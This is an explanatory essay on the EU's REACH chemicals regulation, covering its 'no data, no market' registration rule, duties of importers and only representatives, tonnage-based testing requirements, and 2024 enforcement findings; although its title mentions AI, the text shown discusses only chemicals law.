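# REACH's "no data, no market" rule, its compliance record, and what it suggests for AI

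## What the rule says and why the EU adopted it

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) is the European Union's main law on chemicals. The EU adopted it on 18 December 2006 and brought it into force in stages. The registration rules have applied since 1 June 2008, according to IEEP's *Registration Evaluation Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals REACH* (2022). Under the same law, the EU set up the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki, which receives and checks the registrations.

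The central rule is Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), headed "No data, no market". Nobody may manufacture a chemical substance in the EU or place it on the EU market without a registration, where the law requires one. Article 6 sets the threshold for registration at one tonne a year for each manufacturer or importer. ECHA's *Guidance on registration* (2021) explains that placing a substance on the market includes importing it or giving it away. Because the ban also covers manufacture, a company that makes a chemical in the EU purely for export has to register it like any other.

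The heading of Article 5, "No data, no market", is broader than the rule itself, which makes sale conditional on a registration. A company obtains a registration by filing a dossier that contains every required item. ECHA assesses the quality of the data later, if at all.

### Old and new chemicals before 2007

Before REACH, the EU had two sets of rules for chemicals, and which one applied depended on when a chemical first went on sale. The 100,106 substances that companies had reported as being on the market in September 1981 were classed as "existing", and nobody had to test them systematically. Any later substance was "new", and its maker had to test it before selling more than 10 kg. More tests were due at 100 kg, at one tonne and at each tenfold step up to 1,000 tonnes. These figures come from the European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the White Paper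 (a policy document that comes before a legislative proposal) that led to REACH.

By 2001 there were about 2,700 new substances. Existing ones still made up more than 99% of the total volume on the market, and the Commission estimated that companies were selling about 30,000 of them in quantities above one tonne.

National authorities had taken on comprehensive risk assessments of some 140 priority substances among the old chemicals, but had finished only a small number. The main obstacle was that an authority could demand further tests from industry only after proving that a substance might present a serious risk. The European Commission pointed out that this was almost impossible to prove without test results. Any demand then had to pass through a lengthy committee procedure.

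Companies had little reason to help with assessments. A firm that delayed kept its product on sale until the assessment ended, and in the Commission's experience firms usually produced data when it seemed likely to prevent a restriction. The lack of data also protected producers in court, because an injured person generally had to prove that the chemical had caused the harm, which was often hopeless if nobody had studied its effects.

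About 70% of the new substances, which had been tested systematically, turned out to be dangerous in some respect. That figure does not apply directly to the old substances, because new ones are not a random sample of all chemicals, but the Commission assumed that it could not properly classify most of the old ones. It cited asbestos, benzene and the pesticide DDT as chemicals that had done damage before governments controlled them, because the harm became known only after large-scale use. Treating new and old substances differently also put safer substitutes at a disadvantage. A firm selling one had to pay for tests almost from the first sale, while the older product it hoped to displace needed none.

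The Commission proposed a single system for old and new substances, covering quantities of one tonne or more. It expected about 30,000 substances to enter the system, roughly 80% of which would need only registration. It estimated that testing the existing substances would cost about €2.1 billion over the 11 years to 2012.

Covering so many chemicals meant looking less closely at each one. The White Paper raised the threshold for compulsory testing of new substances from 10 kg to one tonne. It also replaced authorities' general check of every new substance above one tonne with spot checks and computerised screening. The Commission expected no net increase in public resources because authorities would shed work of this kind. A German federal consumer-health institute, the forerunner of today's BfR, objected that the plan more or less abandoned control of new chemicals coming onto the market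 and would yield toxicity data on just under a third of the 100,000 existing ones. The second objection was correct, since only about 30,000 existing substances were above the one-tonne threshold. The first was overstated, because new substances above that threshold still needed data, but the institute was right that the plan would put data on file for more chemicals while reducing official scrutiny of each file.

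### Hazard, exposure and risk

In chemicals law, a hazard is the harm a substance can do because of its own properties, such as causing cancer or poisoning fish. Exposure is the amount that actually reaches a person or a part of the environment, and it depends on how people use the substance. Risk combines the two and is the probability and extent of harm in a particular use. A strong acid is just as corrosive in a sealed reactor as in a bottle of drain cleaner on a bathroom shelf, but the risk differs because people are more likely to come into contact with the drain cleaner.

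Most of the studies in a registration dossier concern hazard. A laboratory can measure a substance's hazards once for everybody who handles it, whereas exposure varies from one user to the next and is harder to find out about. Under the old rules, national authorities often could not even identify all of a chemical's uses.

Article 14 requires companies that register 10 tonnes or more of a substance a year to assess its dangers to human health and the environment, its physical dangers (such as explosion), and whether it persists and builds up in living things. If the substance meets certain hazard criteria, the company must also estimate exposure for each use it has identified and judge the resulting risk. The company records all this in a chemical safety report. The final law is narrower on this point than the European Commission's plan, which called for a preliminary risk assessment in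 every dossier above one tonne.

### Four procedures, one of them a licence

Registration is the first of the four procedures in the law's name. The procedures differ in who must act and what is decided.

| Procedure | Who acts | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A manufacturer or importer files a dossier; ECHA checks that it is complete | Whether that company may make or import the substance at one tonne a year or more |
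| Evaluation | ECHA examines selected dossiers and companies' proposals for tests; Member States examine selected substances | Whether the data meet the legal requirements, and whether a suspected risk calls for more data |
| Authorisation | A company applies; the Commission decides | Whether the company may use a listed substance of very high concern for a particular purpose |
| Restriction | A Member State, or ECHA at the Commission's request, makes a proposal; the Commission decides | Whether the EU bans or limits the making, sale or use of a substance |

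Only authorisation works like a licence. Once a substance is on the authorisation list and its cut-off date has passed, companies need the Commission's permission for any use that isn't exempt. An applicant must show that it adequately controls the risks or, if it can't, that the social and economic benefits outweigh them and no suitable alternative exists. Restriction has the widest reach because it can apply to almost any substance within the law's scope, even if no one has had to register it.

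A registration number shows that a company has filled in every required part of the dossier and paid the fee. It does not mean that ECHA has found the substance safe or the studies in the dossier sound. ECHA checks that the dossier is complete before it grants a number, but the text reproduced in ReachOnline's *Article 20* expressly excludes "the quality or the adequacy of any data" from that check. ECHA's guidance to companies is equally clear on this. Once registered, the substance can in principle circulate freely throughout the EU.

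### One dossier, from preparation to sale

Suppose a company in Ireland wants to import 50 tonnes a year of an industrial solvent. HSA's *Registration*, a guide from the Irish regulator, sets out the steps. The company first sends ECHA an inquiry identifying the solvent, and ECHA checks whether anyone has already registered it. If someone has, ECHA puts the company in touch with the existing registrants, and the company normally joins their shared dossier and pays part of the cost of the data. It still files its own registration, with details such as its tonnage and uses.

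The file has two main parts, a technical dossier and a chemical safety report. The dossier covers the solvent's identity, manufacture, uses, classification and labelling, gives advice on safe use, and summarises the hazard studies. The number of studies required depends on the company's yearly tonnage. At 50 tonnes, the company also needs the chemical safety report.

After the company submits the file through ECHA's online portal, software checks it for viruses and correct file format, among other things. The company then receives a submission number, which does not give it the right to import. Software and ECHA staff next check that the file is complete, and the company hears the result within three weeks of submission. If something is missing, the company generally has four months to make one more attempt. If that attempt fails or the fee stays unpaid, ECHA rejects the registration and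 keeps any fee already paid. If the file is complete, ECHA issues the registration number and the company may begin importing at once.

Within 30 days of the submission date, ECHA must tell the Irish competent authority, which handles REACH for Ireland, that the dossier is in its database. From then on the company must keep the dossier up to date. ECHA may later select it for a compliance check, which does examine whether the data meet the legal requirements, and may order the company to supply missing studies by a deadline. The company has three months to appeal to ECHA's Board of Appeal, and an appeal suspends the order. ECHA does not punish a company that misses the deadline, because member states are responsible for inspections and penalties. In one such decision, ECHA warned the registrants that it would "notify the enforcement authorities of your Member State".

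The Commission decides on authorisations and restrictions but plays no part in ordinary registrations. It can also amend the technical annexes in certain cases, and it settles evaluation decisions when the Member States cannot agree unanimously.

### Which burden moved to industry

People often describe REACH as a reversal of the burden of proof. The idea was central to the reform debate, as the law-review article *Shifting the Burden of Proof in Chemicals Legislation* noted at the time, and official descriptions still use it. Cyprus's Ministry of Labour, for example, tells companies that REACH "places the burden of proof" on them. The phrase combines two duties that lawyers distinguish: the duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade a decision-maker with it.

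REACH moved the duty to produce evidence about chemicals from public authorities to companies. In the recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of the law, the European Parliament and Council explain that manufacturers and importers should generate data on their substances, by new tests if necessary, use the data to assess the risks, and develop and recommend measures to manage them. This duty applies even if no authority suspects the chemical. Previously, officials needed test results to justify asking for test results. The change also puts most of the cost on the companies that sell the product. Article 1 adds the general principle that manufacturers, importers and industrial users are responsible for ensuring that their substances do not harm human health or the environment. The European Parliament and Council tied this to the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act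 on reliable evidence of possible harm while its exact nature or size is still uncertain.

REACH shifted the burden of persuasion from authorities to companies only in authorisation, which covers a small minority of chemicals. In 2001 the Commission estimated that about 1,400 substances would need it, or 5% of those it expected companies to register. For the rest, a company does not have to convince anyone that a chemical is safe before selling it. The company writes its own safety assessment, which stands until an authority challenges it.

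The authorities therefore still have to find bad dossiers and justify restrictions, and both jobs are laborious. The law provides for ECHA to check a percentage of registrations for compliance, so a weak dossier outside that percentage can go unnoticed for years. A proposal for a restriction must demonstrate a risk to human health or the environment, as HSA explains in its guide to the procedure. According to EEB's *REACH Restriction Report* (2023), preparing the proposal places "a heavy burden of data and evidence" on whoever submits it, typically a Member State. EEB, a federation of environmental groups that wants faster restrictions, has an interest in stressing the difficulty, but the law does assign this work to the submitter.

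In 2001 the European Commission wanted a stricter rule. If a producer delayed information or test results, the planned central agency could have closed the assessment without them and recommended measures up to a total ban, so missing data would have counted against the company. Under the restriction procedure the EU adopted, the authority proposing a restriction has to show the risk, and it may have little to work with beyond the thin dossier the company filed.

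## Who must register, inside and outside the EU

Companies outside the EU "have no direct responsibilities under REACH", according to *Only Representatives*, a guide from the Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body. A chemical maker in India or the United States can't register its own product. The EU company that imports the substance must register it, unless the foreign producer has appointed an agent in the EU to do so. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway also apply REACH, and their companies have the same duties.

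### Importers and only representatives

Under REACH, the importer is the person or company in the EU responsible for physically bringing the goods in. That may not be the company on the customs form. EU customs law does not define "importer", according to ECHA's *Enforcement of compliance of imported substances, mixtures and articles* (2025), and an agent can lodge the declaration on someone else's behalf.

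For a mixture, such as a paint or a cleaning product, the importer has to consider each substance separately. A company that imports 20 tonnes a year of a cleaning liquid containing 6% of a detergent is importing 1.2 tonnes of the detergent and must register it. If the liquid contains 4%, the company is importing 0.8 tonnes and does not have to register the detergent, unless its other imports contain enough of it to bring the total to one tonne. To calculate this, the importer needs the recipe, which the supplier may regard as a trade secret.

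Alternatively, the foreign producer can appoint an only representative, a person or company in the EU that takes over the importers' registration duties. Manufacturers of substances, companies that blend mixtures and producers of finished goods may appoint one, but HSA's *Only Representatives (ORs)* explains that foreign distributors may not. A trader who resells another company's chemical therefore has to persuade the manufacturer to appoint a representative or leave registration to the EU buyers.

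A representative needs practical experience of handling chemicals. *Article 8 Only representative of a non-Community manufacturer* (2016) also requires it to keep up-to-date records of the quantities imported and the customers who bought them. The foreign producer must tell its EU importers about the appointment, and the law then treats them as downstream users, meaning companies that use a chemical without being responsible for registering it. The producer can also keep its recipe from its customers, since only the representative needs it for the registration.

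### Three buyers of one chemical

Suppose a manufacturer in India sells the same pigment to companies in Germany, Spain and Poland.

| Company | Tonnes a year | Without an only representative | With an only representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| German buyer | 60 | Registers, 10–100 tonne band | Downstream user |
| Spanish buyer | 50 | Registers, 10–100 tonne band | Downstream user |
| Polish buyer | 0.5 | No duty to register | Downstream user |
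| Agent in Ireland | 110.5 in total | Not involved | Registers, 100–1,000 tonne band |

Without a representative, the German and Spanish companies each register, and the Polish company stays below the threshold. A representative would instead file a single registration for the combined volume. That volume falls into a higher tonnage band, so the representative would have to supply more data than either the German or the Spanish company would have needed.

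The agent's registration covers only pigment from this manufacturer. The German company is an ordinary importer if it also buys two tonnes of the same pigment from a Chinese producer that has no representative, and it must register those two tonnes itself.

The one-tonne threshold applies to each importer, so a foreign manufacturer without a representative could sell 90 tonnes a year through 100 importers, at 0.9 tonnes each, and nobody would have to register. An EU manufacturer making the same 90 tonnes would have to register it.

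The use of only representatives also makes enforcement harder. In a project that began in 2013, customs records led inspectors to importers that had no duty to register because a representative had taken it on, as ECHA (2015) reported in a presentation. The project also turned up a number of "ghost" representatives that were just an address, according to minutes published by ECHA. Most were companies set up while firms were pre-registering chemicals for the later deadlines.

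### Finished goods

REACH defines a finished product, or "article", as any object whose shape, surface or design matters more to its function than its chemical composition does, such as a chair, a shirt or a phone. Article 7 of the regulation sets much lighter duties for these goods.

A company that makes or imports finished goods has to register a substance in them only if the goods contain more than one tonne of it a year in total and are designed to release it in normal or foreseeable use. The perfume in a scented eraser meets the second condition, but rubber particles from a car tyre do not, because their release is an unintended result of wear. ECHA can also demand a registration if it suspects that goods release a substance and the release poses a risk.

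A separate duty covers substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer or persist and build up in living things. The EU's list of these, known as the candidate list, had 253 substances by the end of 2025, according to a summary by the consultancy CIRS Group. A company must notify ECHA if its goods contain a listed substance at more than 0.1% by weight and the total amount of it in those goods exceeds one tonne a year. The company is exempt if it can rule out exposure, including after disposal, or if someone has already registered the substance for that use.

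A notification requires much less information than a registration. The company identifies itself and the substance, and gives the substance's classification, its use in the goods and a rough tonnage, but doesn't have to supply any studies. Under Article 33, which has no tonnage threshold, suppliers of goods above the 0.1% limit must also give business customers enough information to use them safely, and must answer consumers who ask.

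Most substances in imported goods fall outside all of these duties. If an EU furniture maker buys a flame retardant for its sofas, someone must register the chemical once the volume reaches one tonne. A company that imports finished sofas containing the same chemical has no such duty, regardless of volume, as long as the chemical is not on the candidate list and is not meant to be released from the foam. Moving production abroad can therefore remove a chemical from the registration system while people in the EU still use products that contain it.

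### How to count a component

It was unclear whether the 0.1% limit applied to a whole product or to each of its parts. Suppose a 15 kg bicycle has two 100 g rubber grips, each containing 1 g of a listed plasticiser. The plasticiser makes up 1% of each grip but about 0.013% of the bicycle. If the limit applies to the whole bicycle, nobody has to report the plasticiser.

In September 2015, in a case brought by two French trade federations (C-106/14), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a component remains an article after it is built into a larger product. Green and Jeffries (2015), two lawyers who reviewed the judgment, say it clarified what counts as an article. The duties to notify and inform therefore apply to "each of the articles, incorporated as a component of a complex product", as quoted by Out-Law News. ISHN's *European court ruling is favorable to health protection*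 reported that five member states had already read the law this way.

An importer must check every component of the product it brings into the EU, although it often knows less about the parts than an EU producer does. An EU producer has to notify ECHA only about the articles it makes or assembles itself, not about parts that another company made.

The ruling didn't change the tonnage threshold. At 2 g of plasticiser per bicycle, an importer would have to notify ECHA only if it imported more than 500,000 bicycles a year, though the duty to inform customers applies from the first bicycle.

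### Polymers and their monomers

REACH exempts polymers from registration. Polymers are large molecules made by linking many small ones, called monomers. Most plastics are polymers, such as polyethylene, which is made from ethylene. According to the recitals, the exemption is temporary, until there is a practicable and affordable way to identify the polymers that pose a risk. The reform that the Commission dropped in April 2026 included a plan to require registration for some polymers.

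Under Article 6(3), a company that makes or imports a polymer must instead register any monomer that makes up at least 2% of the polymer's weight, if the quantity reaches one tonne a year and nobody further up the supply chain has registered it. This duty is odd because a monomer that has reacted no longer exists as a separate chemical. Polyethylene pellets, for example, contain almost no ethylene.

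Four companies, from Germany, France, Britain and the United States, challenged the rule in Case C-558/07. They argued that registering reacted monomers would be unduly difficult because suppliers outside the EU were a poor source of information, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review's *European Court Rules Monomers To Be Covered By REACh*. The court upheld the requirement on 7 July 2009 (Lipman 2009, *EU High Court Upholds REACH Registration Mandate*). According to a case note by Heselhaus, of the University of Lucerne, the court held that "monomer substances" in Article 6(3) means only reacted monomers that have become part of the polymer, and that the rule breaches neither proportionality nor equal treatment.

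In practice, the duty is a heavier burden for importers. An EU plastics maker usually buys monomer that its supplier has already registered, but an importer of finished polymer has no registered supplier to rely on unless the foreign producer has appointed a representative. In both cases, the authorities receive data on the monomer, such as ethylene, but not on the polymer made from it, such as polyethylene.

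### What inspectors found in 2024

The best recent evidence on whether importers comply comes from REF-12, a project run by the Forum, ECHA's network of national enforcement authorities. During 2024, inspectors in 29 countries carried out 2,603 checks on imported products. They examined 1,211 substances for registration and found 408 exempt, for instance because the company imported less than a tonne. Of the remaining 803 substances, 146 (18%) failed. Nearly all of these had no registration, but in two cases the company had registered and was importing more than its tonnage band allowed.

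| How the substance arrived | Registered by the importer | Registered by an only representative | Not compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 37% | 56% | 7% |
| In a mixture | 38% | 30% | 32% |
| All | 37% | 45% | 18% |

At these rates, about 115 of the 146 failures would have involved mixtures. Importers had registered almost the same share of substances in both groups, so the gap between 7% and 32% arose almost entirely because foreign companies' only representatives covered far fewer of the substances in mixtures. Companies that blend products abroad are plausibly less likely to appoint an only representative than companies that make a single chemical, but the project did not test this.

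Inspectors picked shipments where they expected to find breaches, so the percentages do not describe EU imports in general. They are probably higher than the true average, though nobody knows by how much. Henrik Hedlund, who chairs the Forum, warned in an ECHA podcast against reading them as the odds for "a random product". Countries also chose their targets differently, so the gap between mixtures and single substances could partly reflect where inspectors looked.

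Comparisons with earlier years are just as uncertain, because the earlier projects also covered EU manufacturers. Registrations were missing for 3% of the substances checked in a 2014 project and 6.5% in a 2019 project. The 2024 figure for substances imported on their own is close to the 2019 result.

Among the main supplier countries, Türkiye had the worst record, with 38 of 80 substances failing (48%). The UK followed at 28%, India at 19%, China at 16% and the United States at 7%. Brexit may explain the UK's rate, because registrations held by UK companies became invalid when the UK left the EU, and companies had to repeat them or transfer them to someone in the EU. ECHA offers no explanation for Türkiye's rate.

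ECHA attributes the failures in mixtures mainly to ignorance, but its report is inconsistent about whose. In the summary, it blames companies in the countries concerned for not knowing the EU's rules, while in the conclusions it suggests that EU importers lacked knowledge "or willingness to comply". Inspectors didn't collect evidence on motives. An importer may know the law and still not know what a mixture contains, much the same difficulty that the companies raised in the polymer case. The law makes little allowance for this. Before the 2018 registration deadline, four companies asked for extra time because they couldn't get data on the substances in their mixtures, and none succeeded, according to ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018).

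In 80% of these registration checks, inspectors worked from past import records from customs, so the goods had already cleared the border. These checks found a breach 14% of the time. Joint inspections by customs and chemicals officers matched that rate, the highest of any method, but made up only 5% of the total. For imports, "no data, no market" therefore depends largely on inspectors checking records afterwards. Across the whole project, inspectors mostly responded to breaches with written advice and orders.

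Inspectors also checked whether 1,329 products, mostly finished goods, met the EU's restrictions, and 16% did not. Nickel was over the limit in a fifth of the jewellery tested for it, and inspectors found asbestos in seven of 28 checks on parts for radio-controlled model cars.

Online shopping adds to the problem. In *REACH Regulation* (2026), a briefing for environment ministers, the presidency of the Council of the European Union warned that parcels sent directly to consumers make it harder to inspect often and thoroughly enough. It also cited REF-12 as confirming "the scale of this gap" in compliance, but REF-12 used a targeted sample, which can't show how large the overall gap is.

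### Who holds the registrations

Importers and only representatives now account for 81% of registrations, according to CIRS Group's summary of a report that ECHA published in June 2026. CIRS Group, which sells only-representative services, does not make clear whether the figure covers all registrations or only those made between 2021 and 2025. *ECHA*, a summary of the same report by the European Outdoor Group, a trade body, also describes a falling share for EU manufacturers, although they still make 45% of registrations for new substances.

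For the 2018 deadline, which covered chemicals already on the market at 1 to 100 tonnes a year, ECHA counted 32,515 completed registrations. Importers held 14,028 and "only representatives" held 9,167, which together made up 71% of the total. EU manufacturers held 7,630, and companies that both made and imported the substance held nearly all the rest. Part of the rise since then may be due to Brexit, because British manufacturers now need an importer or an only representative to sell in the EU.

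These figures are counts of registrations, so they don't measure how much of the EU's chemical supply comes from abroad. The Indian pigment maker's 110.5 tonnes of sales, for example, would result in two registrations without a representative but one with a representative.

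## How tonnage decides what data a company must submit

The more of a substance a company makes or imports each year, the more studies it has to submit. Article 12 of the regulation sets thresholds at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Each threshold has its own annex, numbered VII to X, which lists the standard information requirements. REACH Online's *Guidance Note on Fulfilling the Requirements of Annexes VI to XI* explains that these requirements are cumulative, so a company at 1,000 tonnes has to meet those in all four annexes.

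The annexes set a minimum. Whatever its volume, a company must also submit any other relevant information it has, as ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) stresses to small registrants. For example, a company making 5 tonnes a year must submit any cancer study it already owns, but it does not have to commission one.

Companies count their volume by calendar year. A company that reaches the next threshold must immediately tell ECHA what extra information it needs.

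### One substance at four tonnages

The table shows the main health and environmental studies that each tonnage band adds under the August 2023 text of the regulation. The example is a solid organic chemical that is new to the EU and made by one company, which has no existing data on it.

| Tonnes a year | Annex added | Health studies added | Environmental studies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | VII | Skin and eye damage; skin allergy; gene mutations in bacteria; toxicity of a single oral dose | Short-term toxicity to water fleas; growth of algae; whether the chemical breaks down readily |
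| 80 | VIII | Chromosome damage and gene mutations in mammalian cells; toxicity of a single dose by a second route; 28 days of repeated doses; screening for effects on reproduction and development | Short-term toxicity to fish; effects on microbes in sewage sludge; reaction with water; binding to soil and sediment |
| 800 | IX | 90 days of repeated doses; effects on the unborn in one species; a longer reproduction study if earlier results raise concern | Long-term toxicity to water fleas and fish; breakdown in surface water, soil and sediment; build-up in fish; short-term toxicity to soil organisms and plants |
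| 8,000 | X | Effects on the unborn in a second species; the longer reproduction study even without earlier concern | Long-term toxicity to soil and sediment organisms, if the company's safety assessment shows a need |

At 8 tonnes the company must also report physical properties, such as whether the chemical burns or explodes. Most of the health tests at this level use cells or bacteria. The results indicate whether one large dose is poisonous, but not what small doses do over weeks or months.

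At 80 tonnes, the company submits its first study of repeated exposure, which lasts 28 days and uses male and female animals. At 800 tonnes, it adds a 90-day rodent study, which can reveal harm that develops more slowly, and a study of the offspring of animals dosed during pregnancy, usually rats or rabbits. At 8,000 tonnes, it repeats the pregnancy study in whichever of those two species it has not yet used.

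A company may have to do more than its tonnage band normally requires if its test results are worrying. If the bacterial test at 8 tonnes gives a positive result that raises concern, the company must test mammalian cells and then propose a study in live animals. ECHA can also demand the animal study. In one decision, it relied on such positive results to request a study of mutations or DNA damage in live animals under Annex VII, which covers the lowest tonnage band.

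A longer study can also make a shorter one unnecessary. A company that enters the market at 800 tonnes may skip the 28-day study if it has a suitable 90-day study or proposes one. If it instead grows from 80 to 800 tonnes, it will normally have done the 28-day study already and will then have to do the 90-day study as well, so gradual growth can require more test animals.

No public price list gives costs for each of the table's four rows. *What it takes to prepare and maintain a REACH registration dossier*, a factsheet from the European chemical industry's trade body, Cefic, puts the average cost of a registration at €50,000 to €2 million. That includes ECHA's fee, the studies, the company's own staff and the cost of working with other registrants. Cefic estimates that testing a substance made in volumes above 100 tonnes takes 1,500 to 5,000 laboratory animals. The factsheet does not break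 down either figure by study or tonnage band.

### The chemical safety report

From 10 tonnes a year, a company also has to write a chemical safety report, so the company in the example needs one at 80 tonnes but not at 8.

The company uses the study results to derive a level of exposure below which it expects no harm to people, and a similar concentration for the environment. If the chemical is hazardous enough to need an exposure estimate, the company compares the estimate with these levels. If exposure is too high, the company must change the conditions of use, for instance by requiring better ventilation, or exclude that use.

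The description of safe conditions is called an exposure scenario. The company must apply the necessary measures at its own sites and give customers the scenarios with the safety data sheet, according to *The Registration Process*, another guide from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority. A customer that uses the chemical under different conditions generally has to write its own safety report, unless it uses less than a tonne a year.

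The report can't be more reliable than the studies it uses. At 80 tonnes, the company may have to judge the effects of years of workplace exposure from animal data that covers 28 days. The law also allows the report to leave out health risks from the substance's use in cosmetics and in materials that touch food.

Below 10 tonnes, a company can describe exposure briefly by giving the main categories and types of use and the significant routes by which the chemical could reach people or the environment.

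### Testing proposals above 100 tonnes

A company that lacks a study listed in Annex VII or VIII commissions the study and puts the results in the dossier. For studies listed in Annex IX or X, the company first sends ECHA a testing proposal. According to the Health and Safety Authority, testing can begin only after ECHA has issued a decision.

These are generally the longer studies and include those that use the most animals. If a proposal involves vertebrates, ECHA publishes the name of the substance and the hazard to be tested, and anyone who has relevant data gets 45 days to submit it, which may make a new study unnecessary. ECHA can approve the proposal, change the conditions of the test, order additional tests or reject the proposal. If several companies have proposed the same test, they have 90 days to agree on who will do it for all of them, and ECHA picks one if they don't agree.

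For a substance new to the market, ECHA has 180 days to draft its decision. The company gets 30 days to comment, and the Member States then get 30 days to propose changes. Even if nobody objects, about eight months can pass before a laboratory starts work. Cefic reports that some studies take up to three or four years.

A company can sell 800 tonnes of a substance a year before anyone has begun the 90-day study. Under Article 12, a dossier at 100 tonnes or more must include testing proposals for the missing Annex IX and X studies, and ECHA checks only that the required elements are there. For these studies, "no data, no market" therefore requires only a plan to produce the data.

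A company can skip the 28-day study once it has proposed a 90-day one, and the reproductive screening study once it has proposed the fuller pregnancy study. A company selling 800 tonnes may therefore have no results from either kind of study for a time, while a company selling 80 tonnes normally needs both before it can register.

### Lighter requirements below 10 tonnes

The company in the example had to supply all the Annex VII data at 8 tonnes because its chemical was new. A company registering 1 to 10 tonnes of a phase-in substance, a chemical already on the EU market before REACH, may have to supply much less. Under the rule reproduced in REACH Online's *Annex VII*, it must supply the full set only if the chemical meets one of the criteria in Annex III. Otherwise it has to supply only the physical and chemical properties, plus any other relevant data it already has.

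Annex III covers two groups of chemicals:

- those that are likely to cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm in the more serious hazard categories, or to persist and build up in living things
- those that are likely to meet the criteria for any health or environmental hazard and also have widespread uses, particularly in consumer products

Companies decide whether a hazard is "likely" from existing evidence or from computer models that predict a chemical's effects from its structure. If the models miss a hazard, the company may never run the test that would have revealed it. Even a predicted hazard does not always trigger testing. Suppose a model predicts that an old solvent damages the liver, but companies use it only in closed industrial equipment. The solvent falls outside both groups, so a company that registers it at 8 tonnes a year does not have to test its toxicity.

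The EU appears to have chosen this as a compromise. Eerste Kamer's *REACH*, an undated negotiating paper on the Dutch Senate's website, proposed requiring the full data set for only some of the substances in this band. Because fewer companies would then have to supply the full set, it also proposed adding tests for acute toxicity, biodegradation and toxicity to algae, all of which are in Annex VII today.

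*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1692* (2019) kept the lighter rules in force after the final registration deadline for old chemicals in 2018, so that companies registering later would be treated the same as those that had registered on time. The European Commission explained that legislators had wanted to limit the impact of registration on low-volume substances.

### The case for using tonnage

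Tonnage is easy to measure. A company knows how much of a substance it makes or imports, and an inspector can check its figure against invoices or customs records, without either having to make a scientific judgement. A tonnage threshold also applies even when nothing is known about the substance. Hazard would be a more logical basis for deciding what to test, but nobody knows a chemical's hazards until someone has tested it, which was the flaw in the old EU rules.

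Volume is also a rough guide to exposure. Other things being equal, more of a chemical will reach people, rivers and soil if companies sell 8,000 tonnes than if they sell 8. But other things often differ, and the regulation allows for this with intermediates, which are chemicals that a factory turns into other chemicals. A company that ships 8,000 tonnes of an intermediate between sites under strict containment only has to meet Annex VII and supply any other data it already has. Even at 80 tonnes, the ordinary chemical in the example needs more studies than this.

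Relative to sales, registration still costs small producers more than large ones, though the tonnage bands reduce the difference. Suppose the two ends of Cefic's range, €50,000 and €2 million, are the costs of registering 8 and 8,000 tonnes. Spread over one year's output, registration would cost the small producer €6.25 a kilogram and the large one €0.25. If the small producer had to pay for the €2 million dossier, its cost would be €250 a kilogram. The real burden is usually lighter because companies can spread these costs over several years and share the cost of studies with other registrants.

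### What tonnage misses

A chemical's volume does not measure how dangerous it is. Eight tonnes of a potent carcinogen can require fewer studies than 8,000 tonnes of an almost harmless substance. ClientEarth's *No data, no market* (2023), a briefing from an environmental law group campaigning for stricter rules, lists tonnage among the "unfit regulatory triggers" that leave hazardous chemicals unidentified.

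Cancer is the clearest case. The bacterial test required at the lowest level can detect chemicals that cause mutations, but some chemicals cause cancer in other ways, such as by making tissue grow abnormally. Repeated-dose studies can show early signs of such growth, but the law does not normally require them below 10 tonnes. If a model predicts that an old chemical causes cancer, Annex III requires its registrant to submit the full Annex VII data set, which includes no cancer study.

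Even at 1,000 tonnes or more, ECHA can require a cancer study only if the chemical has widespread uses or people are exposed to it often or for long periods. There must also be a warning sign, such as abnormal growth in a repeated-dose study or a suspicion that the chemical causes inherited mutations. A company that makes or imports less than 10 tonnes will usually lack both the cancer study and the repeated-dose study that might have shown the need for one. Without these tests, nobody can count the carcinogens that go unnoticed.

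Like the one-tonne threshold for registration, the bands depend on each company's volume, not on the total sold in the EU. If 50 companies each import 9 tonnes of a chemical, none of them has to supply a 28-day study, but a single company importing the same total of 450 tonnes would have to supply or propose a 90-day study. The difference matters most when every registrant is small, because if even one registrant is above 100 tonnes, its band requires the additional data, and ECHA receives them for the substance as a whole.

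Still, only the larger companies must supply those data. In one decision with a deadline of August 2026, ECHA required registrants subject to Annex IX to submit long-term studies on fish and aquatic invertebrates, and told the companies that what each had to provide depended on its tonnage band.

ECHA could base data requirements on the combined tonnage of all companies registering a substance, since it holds all the registrations. Combined tonnage is already one of the criteria for choosing which substances Member States should evaluate. But if it also determined data requirements, a company could suddenly need new studies because a competitor increased its sales.

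Sharp thresholds also give companies a reason to stay just below them. Going from 99 to 100 tonnes adds all the Annex IX requirements, although exposure barely changes.

### Industry's reply on cost and animals

ClientEarth wants companies in the 1–10 tonne band to supply data on repeated-dose toxicity, persistence, build-up in living things, and effects on the hormonal, nervous and immune systems, among other things. It also wants them to carry out a chemical safety assessment. In its view, these requirements should go beyond the carcinogenicity data the Commission promised in its 2020 chemicals strategy.

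Industry replies that such data are expensive and that producing them uses many animals. Cefic's figures give some support to the point about expense. If a company sells 8 tonnes of a chemical a year at €10 a kilogram, its yearly revenue is €80,000, and even a €50,000 registration would take most of that. If the required studies cost several times as much, the company could decide to stop selling the chemical, whether or not it is dangerous.

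The figures are less useful for judging ClientEarth's proposal. Cefic has an interest in presenting the burden as heavy, and its cost range is too wide to indicate much about the cost of a typical low-volume dossier. Its animal numbers are for substances above 100 tonnes, which need studies that ClientEarth did not necessarily want for every low-volume chemical. The objection about animals still has merit, because the standard repeated-dose study uses live animals and the low-volume band covers many chemicals. Article 13 requires companies to assess human toxicity without animal tests whenever possible, so the number of extra animals would depend on how many of the new requirements companies could meet by other methods.

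### Low-tonnage data after April 2026

On 27 April 2026, Commissioner Jessika Roswall told Members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose a revision of REACH. It would instead simplify the law through comitology, in which the Commission and Member State experts amend the technical annexes without passing a full new law. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), published the next day, concluded that higher data requirements for the low tonnage bands "could still be proposed" this way.

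That was a reading of what the procedure allows, not a Commission commitment, and extra studies would fit awkwardly into an exercise meant to simplify the rules. The Commission has changed data requirements this way before, in an amending regulation that revised what companies must do after a positive mutation test.

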